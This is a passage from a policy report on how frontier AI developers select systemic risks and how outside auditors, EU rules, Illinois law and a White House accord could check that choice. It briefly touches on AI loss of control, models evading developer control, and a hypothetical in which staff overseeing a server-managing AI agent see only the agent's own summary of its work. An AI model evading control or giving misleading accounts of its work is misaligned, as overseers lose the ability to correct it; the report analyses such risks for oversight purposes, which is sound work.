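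In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of risks. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had listed only autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company was concerned about misuse of models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and said the new category built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

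OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached different decisions about harmful manipulation, although they were considering the same technology and much of the same published research. OpenAI thought the problem belonged mostly outside its framework, while Google DeepMind thought it could define a level of capability that would call for action. The final Code, which includes harmful manipulation among its mandatory risks, was published after OpenAI's decision and before Google DeepMind's. It may have influenced Google DeepMind, but the company cited its research as the reason.

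OpenAI returned manipulation to its lists of risks in May 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework has three tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three but is still "in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. It also believes that monitoring after release may be a better response to many of these risks than evaluating models beforehand.

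That view has some merit, because an influence campaign may involve hundreds of accounts over several weeks, and a laboratory test of one model would miss most of it. But monitoring after release cannot inform the decision to release. The published approach is also hard to reconcile with the Code's requirements for model evaluations and measurable tiers. The framework OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

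Other companies have lengthened their lists:

- Microsoft tracked weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). The 2026 version adds thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation.
- Meta's earlier framework dealt with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons. Its current one adds loss of control, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the revision as broader and more rigorous.
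- xAI had only two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Six months later it adopted an approach that follows the Code's safety chapter.

The timing suggests that the Code has pushed signatories towards the same four risks, but models also became more capable over this period, which gave companies other reasons to revise their policies. Meta had not signed the Code, so a commitment under it cannot explain Meta's change.

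### Risks beyond the Code's four

Some frameworks name categories outside the mandatory four, but most of these are closely related to loss of control. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, Google DeepMind tracks automated AI research, and Microsoft has separate thresholds for advanced autonomy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places self-improvement under loss of control, so the same danger can appear as an additional risk in one document and as part of a mandatory risk in another.

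No major developer appears to have published a framework or model report that uses the Code's process to select a different kind of harm, such as large-scale discrimination, as an additional systemic risk. xAI comes closest to describing how this could happen. It reserves the right to assess other risks relevant to a particular model, and says it continuously checks whether emerging risk domains meet its thresholds for significance and severity. Cohere pays attention to a broader range of domains, but this doesn't establish that it considers any of the risks in them systemic in the Code's sense.

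Developers answer the criticism that their lists are too short by pointing to their other policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that many companies have comprehensive policies for a broad range of risks and use their frontier frameworks to apply extra scrutiny to the most severe ones. Microsoft likewise puts its frontier models through its general AI governance programme. The programme includes evaluations and measures to reduce risk, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary report to the OECD.

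A developer may have a capable team working on a risk that its frontier framework leaves out, but that team may not have a danger threshold, outside evaluators or the power to delay a release. OpenAI, for instance, does real research on emotional well-being, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't make a model's release depend on the results.

### Outside ratings

Outside groups have scored these choices, but their results are more useful for finding gaps in published policies than for judging whether a company picked the right risks. In the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment because OpenAI had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of external testers. Both reasons concern testing for risks rather than choosing them.

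xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall. Mistral, a French developer that has signed the Code, came last. The reviewers also flagged the industry's turn to military uses of AI as an emerging source of harm. None of the lists in the table has a category for it, and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' risk management in more detail. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, carried out the 2025 review of 12 frameworks, which found that the frameworks gave few reasons for excluding risks. Most developers also scored close to zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks kept to predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the scores are partly out of date. Google DeepMind's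 current framework, for example, has a section on risk identification.

Because these ratings rely mostly on public documents, a company can raise its score by publishing a better document, without changing what its staff do. The ratings can also miss safety work that a company has not made public. Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that ratings by the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI did not take all of its safety work into account.

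Fuller disclosure by companies would help with part of this problem. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still depend largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

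## What laws and pledges ask outside auditors to check

As of early December 2026, no law or pledge clearly requires an outside auditor to judge whether a developer chose the right risks. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will mainly check whether companies obey the law and follow their own frameworks. Signatories of the EU's Code must judge whether their own risk management is good enough, but can do so without outside help. Six American companies have told the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December, but their announced commitments do not define what those auditors will examine.

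The European Commission has wider powers than any of these auditors because it can investigate a risk that a developer left off its list, though it decides for itself whether to do so.

### Outside checks under the Code

The only firm role the Code gives outsiders is testing models. Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's text, qualified external evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk on the developer's list, in addition to the developer's own tests. They need expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models, and the developer must give them enough time, access and information. If a developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without them. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

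These evaluators do not review the list. In the earlier companion app example, nobody would have to test for emotional dependence. An evaluator studying manipulation might notice the problem by chance in the model's conversations, and the AI Office might then read about it, because the developer must normally pass on any available reports from its evaluators.

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft allowed outside testing to include a review of "appropriate elements of the evidence" that the company had collected. A reviewer with that evidence could have asked how the company compiled its list of risks, though the draft did not require this. Appendix 3.5 in the final version covers only model evaluations.

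Measure 8.1 comes closer to an audit of risk selection. Signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another suitable independent body, that their processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk are adequate. The Code's glossary counts identification as part of systemic risk assessment, so anyone who gives this assurance should consider whether the company's way of choosing risks is adequate.

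However, the company can give that job to its own internal auditors. The Code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company with a capable internal audit team could argue that outsiders aren't necessary, and the Code doesn't settle whether that argument is correct. Even if a company hires an outside auditor, Measure 8.1 requires the auditor to report only to the board or a similar body, not to the AI Office or the public.

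The Code addresses adequacy most directly in Measure 1.3, which sets out the yearly self-assessment. Signatories must judge whether the framework's processes are appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models, given how they expect to develop and release those models over the next 12 months. They must also explain any departures from the framework and plan how to prevent more. An incident suggesting that a model's risks are no longer acceptable can bring the assessment forward.

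That judgement could cover risk selection, because a process that overlooks a major systemic risk is not appropriate for the risks stemming from the model. But the people doing the assessment will probably start from the risks they already know about, so a team that missed a risk once may well miss it again. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office their frameworks and any updates within five business days, but it does not expressly require them to send the assessment, so officials would have to ask for it.

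Officials automatically receive the developer's Model Report for each model. Measure 7.3 of the Code requires the report to describe how the developer identified systemic risks and to explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. Those assumptions would be useful to an auditor because data can show whether they are wrong. For example, a developer might have dropped emotional dependence as a risk because it expected most customers to use the model for office work, and a year of usage records could show otherwise. But the Code does not require any outside party to verify the developer's description of how it identified risks before the AI Office receives it.

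### What the European Commission can investigate

The EU AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over developers of general-purpose models, whether or not they have signed the Code. The first is to ask for documents and information, as the European Commission's *Article 91* page explains. These could include a developer's reasons for dropping a risk.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may also evaluate the model itself to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* summary, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do these evaluations and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.

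The power to investigate systemic risks matters here because the Act does not limit it to the risks the developer listed. If doctors across several countries reported patients who had become dependent on the companion apps, the panel could raise an alert and the Commission could send experts to test the model for that risk. The experts would evaluate the model, not the company's procedure, but if they found a systemic risk the developer had never listed, that would be strong evidence that the developer's selection of risks had gone wrong.

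Article 93 covers the measures that can follow, and no private auditor has comparable authority. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91*, these measures include mitigating an identified systemic risk, restricting a model's sale, and withdrawing or recalling it.

A Commission evaluation differs from a regular audit because the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model but does not require it to. A developer can therefore go years without an evaluation, whereas an auditor could examine every developer's list each year.

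The European Commission also drafted rules on how it would select and involve outside experts, and on safeguards for companies facing a possible fine, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission has since adopted an implementing regulation on these matters, Regulation 2026/1755.

The Commission could not use these powers until August 2026, a year after the rules for general-purpose models took effect. The delay was meant to give developers time to work with the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Through the requests for information it sent that month, the Office can learn why a developer made its choices, but officials must judge those reasons themselves.

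### The Illinois audit

Illinois places the clearest legal duty on large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. It was the third American state to pass a safety law for these developers, after California and New York, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond those states' laws. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

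The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some companies to publish a framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model. Every year, an independent third party must audit whether the company complied. The Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations.

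The auditor mainly checks that the company's framework describes its approach to ten required matters and that staff do what the framework describes. These matters include the thresholds the company uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and its internal use of models. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

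The Act largely avoids the problem of risk selection because lawmakers chose the risks themselves. The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
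- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A list of risks set by law has an advantage over the Code's approach. A company can't drop biological weapons from its framework because the risk is expensive to test for, and the auditor doesn't have to decide which risks matter. But the list is short, and only lawmakers can extend it. It does not include manipulation, which every signatory of the Code must assess. It might also exclude a cyberattack that criminals direct closely with a model's help at each step, because the definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

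The companion apps would almost certainly fall outside it too, because none of the listed acts describes emotional dependence.

An auditor might, however, have to check whether a framework covers all the risks within the definition. Suppose a framework sets thresholds for biological weapons but none for theft by AI agents acting alone. The definition covers theft, so the auditor could report that the framework is incomplete. The company could reply that nobody can foresee a model stealing more than $1 billion in one incident, and that the Act only requires the company to describe how it sets thresholds. The Act does not specify whether the auditor should accept the company's view of what is foreseeable, so the outcome will depend largely on how the first auditors and the state's attorney general interpret it.

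The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models could also bring risk selection into the audit, because the auditor checks compliance with it. If a company claimed to have assessed every catastrophic risk but had never considered extortion, the auditor would have good reason to object. The company could defend the claim if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

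A company that makes a material change to its framework, such as removing a category of risk, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would apply to a change like OpenAI's removal of persuasion in 2025, if the risk came within the Act's definition. The auditor would confirm that the company published a justification on time, but the Act does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether the justification was sound.

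The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may set security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or take no notes. Because access depends on the audit's scope, an auditor could probably demand a memo on how the company set its cyberattack threshold, but not one on why it decided against assessing discrimination.

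The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The report has to describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, so outsiders should at least learn what the auditor looked at.

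A company that fails to have the audit done or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For the smallest companies the law covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

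The penalties could also affect how companies write their frameworks. Specific promises are much easier for the auditor to check and the attorney general to enforce than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise little. A check of adequacy would counter that incentive, because the auditor could criticise a framework for promising too little even if the company had followed it fully.

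The first audits may be modest because the auditors will have only a short record to examine. The duty to follow a published framework and the audit duty both begin on 1 January 2028.

### Other American laws and bills

Illinois modelled much of its act on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are both law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither law requires a yearly independent audit. Both laws require the companies they cover to publish frameworks, so outsiders can compare companies' risks, but no auditor has to examine how a company arrived at those risks.

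Lawmakers in California and Virginia have since turned to the auditors themselves. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, lists three measures among the year's new state laws:

- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the bodies that would audit AI companies.
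- California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

None of the three, as the Coalition describes them, requires a developer to have its choice of risks audited. SB 813 could matter most, because its working groups will help decide what a competent audit includes and could add risk selection. The Coalition, an advocacy group that testified in favour of stronger oversight at hearings on the California measures, says the auditors' task is to verify that a company follows the law and its own safety protocols.

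Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties proposed a national law, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill came out of a larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The June draft of that proposal already had a part on "independent verification".

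OpenAI announced in September that it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The support is notable because OpenAI would have to pay for the audits, but large developers also have an interest in a single national rule, and avoiding a patchwork of state rules is one of the bill's stated aims.

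The FRONTIER Act's prospects were uncertain in the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached a vote of the full House. The sponsors' description of the Act mentions both independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, but does not specify whether auditors would judge the assessments or only confirm that companies had carried them out.

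Illinois's act lets a company comply by following a federal law instead, if state officials consider the federal requirements at least substantially equivalent. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits of the company's "assessment of catastrophic risks". That wording is broader than Illinois's own audit of compliance, and a federal law that matched it could give auditors more room to question how a company assessed its risks. Those audits would still cover only catastrophic risks, not the wider range of harms in the Code.

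### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally binding, but it may produce the first audits under any of these arrangements. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on voluntary standards, including independent audits and protection against models gaining unintended access to computer systems. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

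The six companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The list includes Meta, which declined to sign the European Code, but not Microsoft.

The September text had no deadlines. In early December the companies met the administration's AI task force and, as Stan reports, agreed to the following:

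- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- also by 31 January, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audits and don't define their scope. The closest to a definition is the White House's statement, quoted by Stan, that the companies will hire auditors to "monitor model safety". Reading test results once a quarter could fit that description, and so could questioning the whole list of risks.

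The order of the deadlines suggests that the auditors' work will be narrower. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start without definite standards to audit against. The standards will be the companies' own and will concern technical controls, such as limits on what a model can access. An auditor who compared a company's controls with those standards would be checking whether the company adheres to them.

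The announced commitments don't prevent a company from asking its new auditor to review how it selects risks, and a contract signed in December could include that task. The administration could also set a scope for the audits later. The Straits Times reports that Trump has said he plans to create a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could ask all six companies for the same kind of audit.

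### The instruments compared

The table shows what each instrument would have an outsider check and whether that includes the choice of risks.

| Instrument | Binding? | Adherence or adequacy? | Does it reach risk selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Appendix 3.5: outside model evaluators | Voluntary | Neither; evaluators test the model | No, only risks already on the list |
| Code, Measure 8.1: assurance to the board | Voluntary | Adequacy | Yes in principle, but internal auditors may do it |
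| Code, Measure 1.3: yearly framework assessment | Voluntary | Both | Arguably, but the company assesses itself |
| Code, Measure 7.3: Model Report | Voluntary | Neither; the company describes its process | Yes, but no outsider has to verify the description |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Compliance with the Act, and the risks themselves | Yes, if the Commission decides to investigate |
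| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from January 2028 | Mainly adherence | Only within the Act's definition of catastrophic risk |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Binding | No yearly independent audit | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New state laws, according to the Transparency Coalition | Standards and registration for auditors | Depends on the standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | New state law, but only for a study | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
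| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, before Congress in September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Undefined, but probably adherence | Not required |

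## The standards an auditor could apply

An auditor needs criteria for judging whether a developer chose the right risks, and no existing standard provides them for general-purpose models. International risk management standards describe how to look for risks but leave the organisation to decide which ones matter, and the new European AI standards cover finished AI systems, not the models inside them. An auditor would have to combine parts of these standards with the more precise parts of the Code.

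### Five tests for audit criteria

Auditors call the benchmarks they use "criteria". *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), gives general rules for choosing them. It covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. The IAASB wrote it with accountancy firms in mind, but its reasoning holds for any auditor. In the standard's example, one auditor might measure a company's customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and they could reach different conclusions.

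ISAE 3000 sets five tests for suitable criteria:

- Relevance: the results help readers of the report make decisions.
- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. (This is about the criteria, not the developer's list of risks.)
- Reliability: different auditors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the results are free from bias.
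- Understandability: readers can understand the results.

If the criteria are unsuitable and nobody can fix them, the auditor must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An auditor who discovers the problem partway through must consider withdrawing, and one who continues cannot give a clean conclusion. The IAASB requires suitable criteria at both of its levels of assurance, so the auditor can't avoid the problem by offering the lower one.

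### How "appropriate" and "state of the art" perform

The Code relies heavily on the terms "state-of-the-art" and "appropriate". Neither appears in Measure 2.1, but both affect it indirectly. A developer's framework must be state-of-the-art, which the European Commission's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The developer must also judge each year whether its processes are appropriate, meaning suitable and necessary.

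Both terms are relevant, since a regulator or customer wants to know whether a company's search for risks suited its model and used good methods. But neither is complete, because an auditor could report that a process was appropriate without examining any of the risks the company rejected, and the reader wouldn't know.

These standards fail most clearly on reliability. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, treats criteria as reliable if "similarly qualified practitioners" would reach reasonably consistent judgments with them. Suppose a developer held a two-day workshop on companion apps, read 20 papers and decided that emotional dependence was not a systemic risk. One auditor might call that process appropriate, while another might expect interviews with psychiatrists and heavy users. Auditors with similar expertise would disagree less, but two psychiatrists could still differ over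 how much research was enough.

European documents also define "state of the art" in conflicting ways. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, equates it with generally accepted good practice and says it need not include experimental research. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Commission used almost the same definition when it requested AI standards. A developer that relied on a careful literature review might therefore meet the draft standard's definition but not the Code's. The Code might require something newer, such as using an AI model to search millions of conversations for harms that nobody had predicted.

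"Appropriate" is also weak on neutrality. A developer can satisfy it with "best practice", which the Code defines as the methods that developers accept as best, so the companies under audit help to set their own benchmark. If the industry came to accept unexplained exclusions as best practice, an auditor would struggle to object to them. "State of the art" is more neutral because universities and government institutes also work at the forefront of research.

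As for understandability, readers may take "appropriate" as stronger praise than it is, and "state of the art" could mean either cutting-edge or merely up to date.

Under ISAE 3000, criteria are presumed suitable if they come from law or from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent due process, unless there are indications to the contrary. Independent experts drafted the Code over several rounds of feedback, so an auditor could fairly argue that the presumption applies to it. However, the IAASB explicitly rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as suitable criteria.

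Other parts of the Code are more useful to an auditor. Measure 2.1 names sources of information that the developer must take into account, such as serious incidents, and an auditor can check whether it did. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep their reasons for choosing a particular method if they rely on it to comply. Two of the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also help:

- Appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A developer that dismissed a risk after a brief look should therefore be able to show that the brief look settled the matter.
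- Developers should project current trends in adoption and research when they identify systemic risks. It isn't enough that few people use a feature today.

The European Commission's October checklist on responsibility within companies draws on a legal reading of the Code and good practice from other safety-critical industries. It could be a model for making the vaguer wording checkable.

Without such a checklist for Measure 2.1, an auditor could limit the audit to the parts that have suitable criteria. ISAE 3000 allows this, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. An auditor might, for instance, confirm that a company considered every example in Appendix 1.1 of the Code but offer no view on the final list. Such a narrow report would be honest but of limited use, and the IAASB advises auditors to consider whether it would meet its readers' needs.

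### Guidance standards

Four of the best-known documents on managing risk are guidance. Companies can follow them and auditors can borrow from them, but nobody can be certified against them.

ISO 31000 is a general guide to managing risk in any organisation. It recommends finding, recognising and describing risks whether or not the organisation controls their sources. It also recommends considering emerging risks, gaps in knowledge, and the biases and assumptions of the people involved, which gives an auditor grounds to ask about groupthink. But it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which is a weakness when auditing for systemic risks. Unless a developer had made public safety one of its objectives, it could list lawsuits from users' families as a risk and leave out the harm to the users.

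IEC 31010, the companion to ISO 31000, describes dozens of techniques for assessing risk, along with their strengths and limits. It doesn't require any particular technique, but an auditor could still use it to question a company that had relied on brainstorming alone.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI and extends risk identification to effects on individuals, communities and societies. Gipiškis and colleagues mention it among several standards that list sources of risk, measures against them, or both. Most of the sources it lists are ways an AI system can go wrong, such as poor data or a lack of transparency. They would help a team explain how a harm might arise, but not determine whether the harm was systemic.

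The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, comes closest to covering exclusions. It recommends that organisations start by measuring the most significant risks and document those they will not or cannot measure. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI names 12 risks, one of which includes users' emotional entanglement with AI systems. A developer that worked through the supplement would have had to consider the companion apps, but it could still have decided not to assess them.

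### Standards with requirements

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international AI standard against which a company can be certified. It requires the company to follow a consistent process for assessing AI risks and to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The company must also justify which of the standard's controls it has adopted and which it has left out. The standard does not apply this rule to the choice of risks, where it would also be excellent. The company also decides which of its activities the management system covers. A certificate is therefore evidence that an orderly process exists, but little evidence that the list of risks is good.

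The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a suite of standards for the AI Act. The first to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). An auditor can check its requirements, but BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act and particularly to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. Article 17 does not cover systemic risks from general-purpose models.

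The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is closer to what an auditor would need. Its clause on risk identification covers a system's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable misuse, its characteristics, and the hazards and scenarios that could follow. Misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and it includes interactions with other AI systems. Unlike ISO 31000, which deals with risks to the organisation, the draft deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels.

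However, the draft's method starts from an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so the method would suit a developer's own chatbot better than the model behind it. The text may also change, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German public consultation on it closed only on 11 November 2026. Signatories of the Code may be able to rely on international standards, but only so far as those standards cover the Code's provisions. None of the standards described here covers the decision about which risks are systemic.

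The way the European standards were developed also raises questions. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) confirmed that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a favourable consultation, with any comments left for the next version. The two bodies called this exceptional and temporary, and said the consultations remained open to everyone. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). These concerns don't show that the standards are bad, but the presumption in favour of standards from expert bodies depends on a transparent process, so a careful auditor would test them against the five characteristics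 rather than assume they are suitable.

### Techniques for finding risks

The Code requires a "structured process" for identifying risks but does not name a technique. Other industries use several, and an auditor might reasonably expect a developer to use at least one.

Structured what-if analysis is the quickest technique. A facilitator takes a mixed group through prepared questions, and the group records what could happen, what protection exists and what further action is needed. For the companion apps, someone might ask, "What if the heaviest users are lonely teenagers?" or "What if the company shuts the app down overnight?" A shutdown might distress thousands of people at once, a danger the team may not have considered. The technique suits the early stage of compiling candidate risks, but the results depend heavily on who takes part.

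A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is slower and more systematic. Chemical engineers use it to go through a plant one part at a time, applying guide words such as "more", "early" and "other than" to find deviations from the design. A developer could apply it to an AI agent that submits changes to a widely used piece of open-source software:

- "More" might mean thousands of changes in an hour, too many for volunteers to review.
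- "Early" might mean a change that goes live before anyone has tested it.
- "Other than" might mean code that does something different from its description.

A team couldn't do this for every use of a general-purpose model, so it would have to pick the important ones, and that choice would itself need checking.

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for accidents that happen because people or machines lose control of a process, even when no component breaks. Analysts map who controls what and examine each command. Suppose hospital staff can pause an AI agent that manages the hospital's servers. They might fail to pause it when they should, pause it when that causes harm, pause it too late, or let it restart too soon. The analysts then look for causes, and might find that the staff see only the agent's own summary of its work. Developers must already consider loss of control,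 so STPA would mostly improve their scenarios rather than add new risks to their lists.

Checklists are a simpler safeguard. Gipiškis and colleagues designed their catalogue of risk sources partly as a checklist, and they recommend using it alongside experienced specialists who know the literature and past incidents. They warn that the catalogue is not exhaustive and that no team can be certain it has missed nothing.

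### Judging the process or the list

Criteria can concern the process a developer followed or the results it produced. Process criteria are easier to apply, because a company can show the auditor minutes, drafts and the names of the experts it consulted. They are also easier to satisfy with paperwork. For example, a team could hold a what-if workshop, record 200 questions and mark every awkward answer "not specific to advanced capabilities". An auditor who checked only that the workshop took place would have to pass the team.

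Outcome criteria require the list to contain the right risks. That is simple to check for the four mandatory risks, since a signatory's list without cyber offence is plainly wrong. For any other risk, people would have to agree on whether it belongs on the list, and they often don't. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes tests for cybersecurity as quite mature but those for harmful manipulation as being at an early stage. The editors of the series it belongs to wrote that there was not yet a clear scientific consensus on the issues the series covers. Those studies deal with which models pose systemic risk, a slightly different question from which risks a developer should select, but both questions depend on much of the same evidence.

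An auditor also could not simply require a list of risks to match existing tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and a set of benchmarks, AILuminate, that covers 12 risks. These collections reflect what researchers have learned to measure, so using them as the standard would have the same weakness as OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable.

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a bank estimates how many of its loans will go unpaid. Nobody knows the true figure, so the auditor judges whether the estimate is reasonable. An auditor of risk selection could likewise judge whether well-informed people with the same evidence could reasonably have dropped a risk. This standard would leave room for honest disagreement about the risk of discrimination, but it would catch a developer that dropped the risk of emotional dependence because of an assumption that its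 own usage records contradicted.

Auditors would sometimes disagree about what is reasonable, so this test is less reliable than counting workshops. It is still worth including because an audit of process alone could miss the failure it was meant to find.

### A set of usable criteria

The criteria below are a synthesis of the sources discussed in this section, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the report's intended users helped to choose the criteria, so an auditor should agree on them with others besides the developer, ideally including the AI Office. The auditor should also print the criteria in the report, since readers need access to them and many standards must be bought.

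1. The developer considered all five types of risk in the Code and every example listed under them, and recorded what it decided about each.
2. It used incident reports, near misses, usage data, outside research and information from the AI Office, and it took account of where adoption and capabilities were heading.
3. It used at least one structured technique and one checklist from outside the company, with participants who understood both the model and the possible harms.
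4. It looked for harm to users and the public, not only to the company.
5. It gave a written reason for dropping each risk, based on the legal definition of systemic risk and not on the difficulty of measuring it. If it dismissed a risk after only a brief look, the evidence was conclusive.
6. The final list includes all four mandatory risks.
7. For every risk the developer dropped, qualified people with the same evidence could reasonably have made the same decision.

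## How an auditor would look for missing risks and weak reasons for exclusion

A risk can be missing from a developer's final list because nobody thought of it or because somebody considered it and dropped it. An auditor would look for risks nobody thought of by compiling a separate list and comparing it with the developer's. The auditor would check the dropped risks by testing the developer's reasons against its records and outside evidence.

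This procedure is only a proposal. It applies general recommendations for AI auditing to how developers choose risks, and borrows methods from ecology, software inspection and hospital safety.

### The order of work

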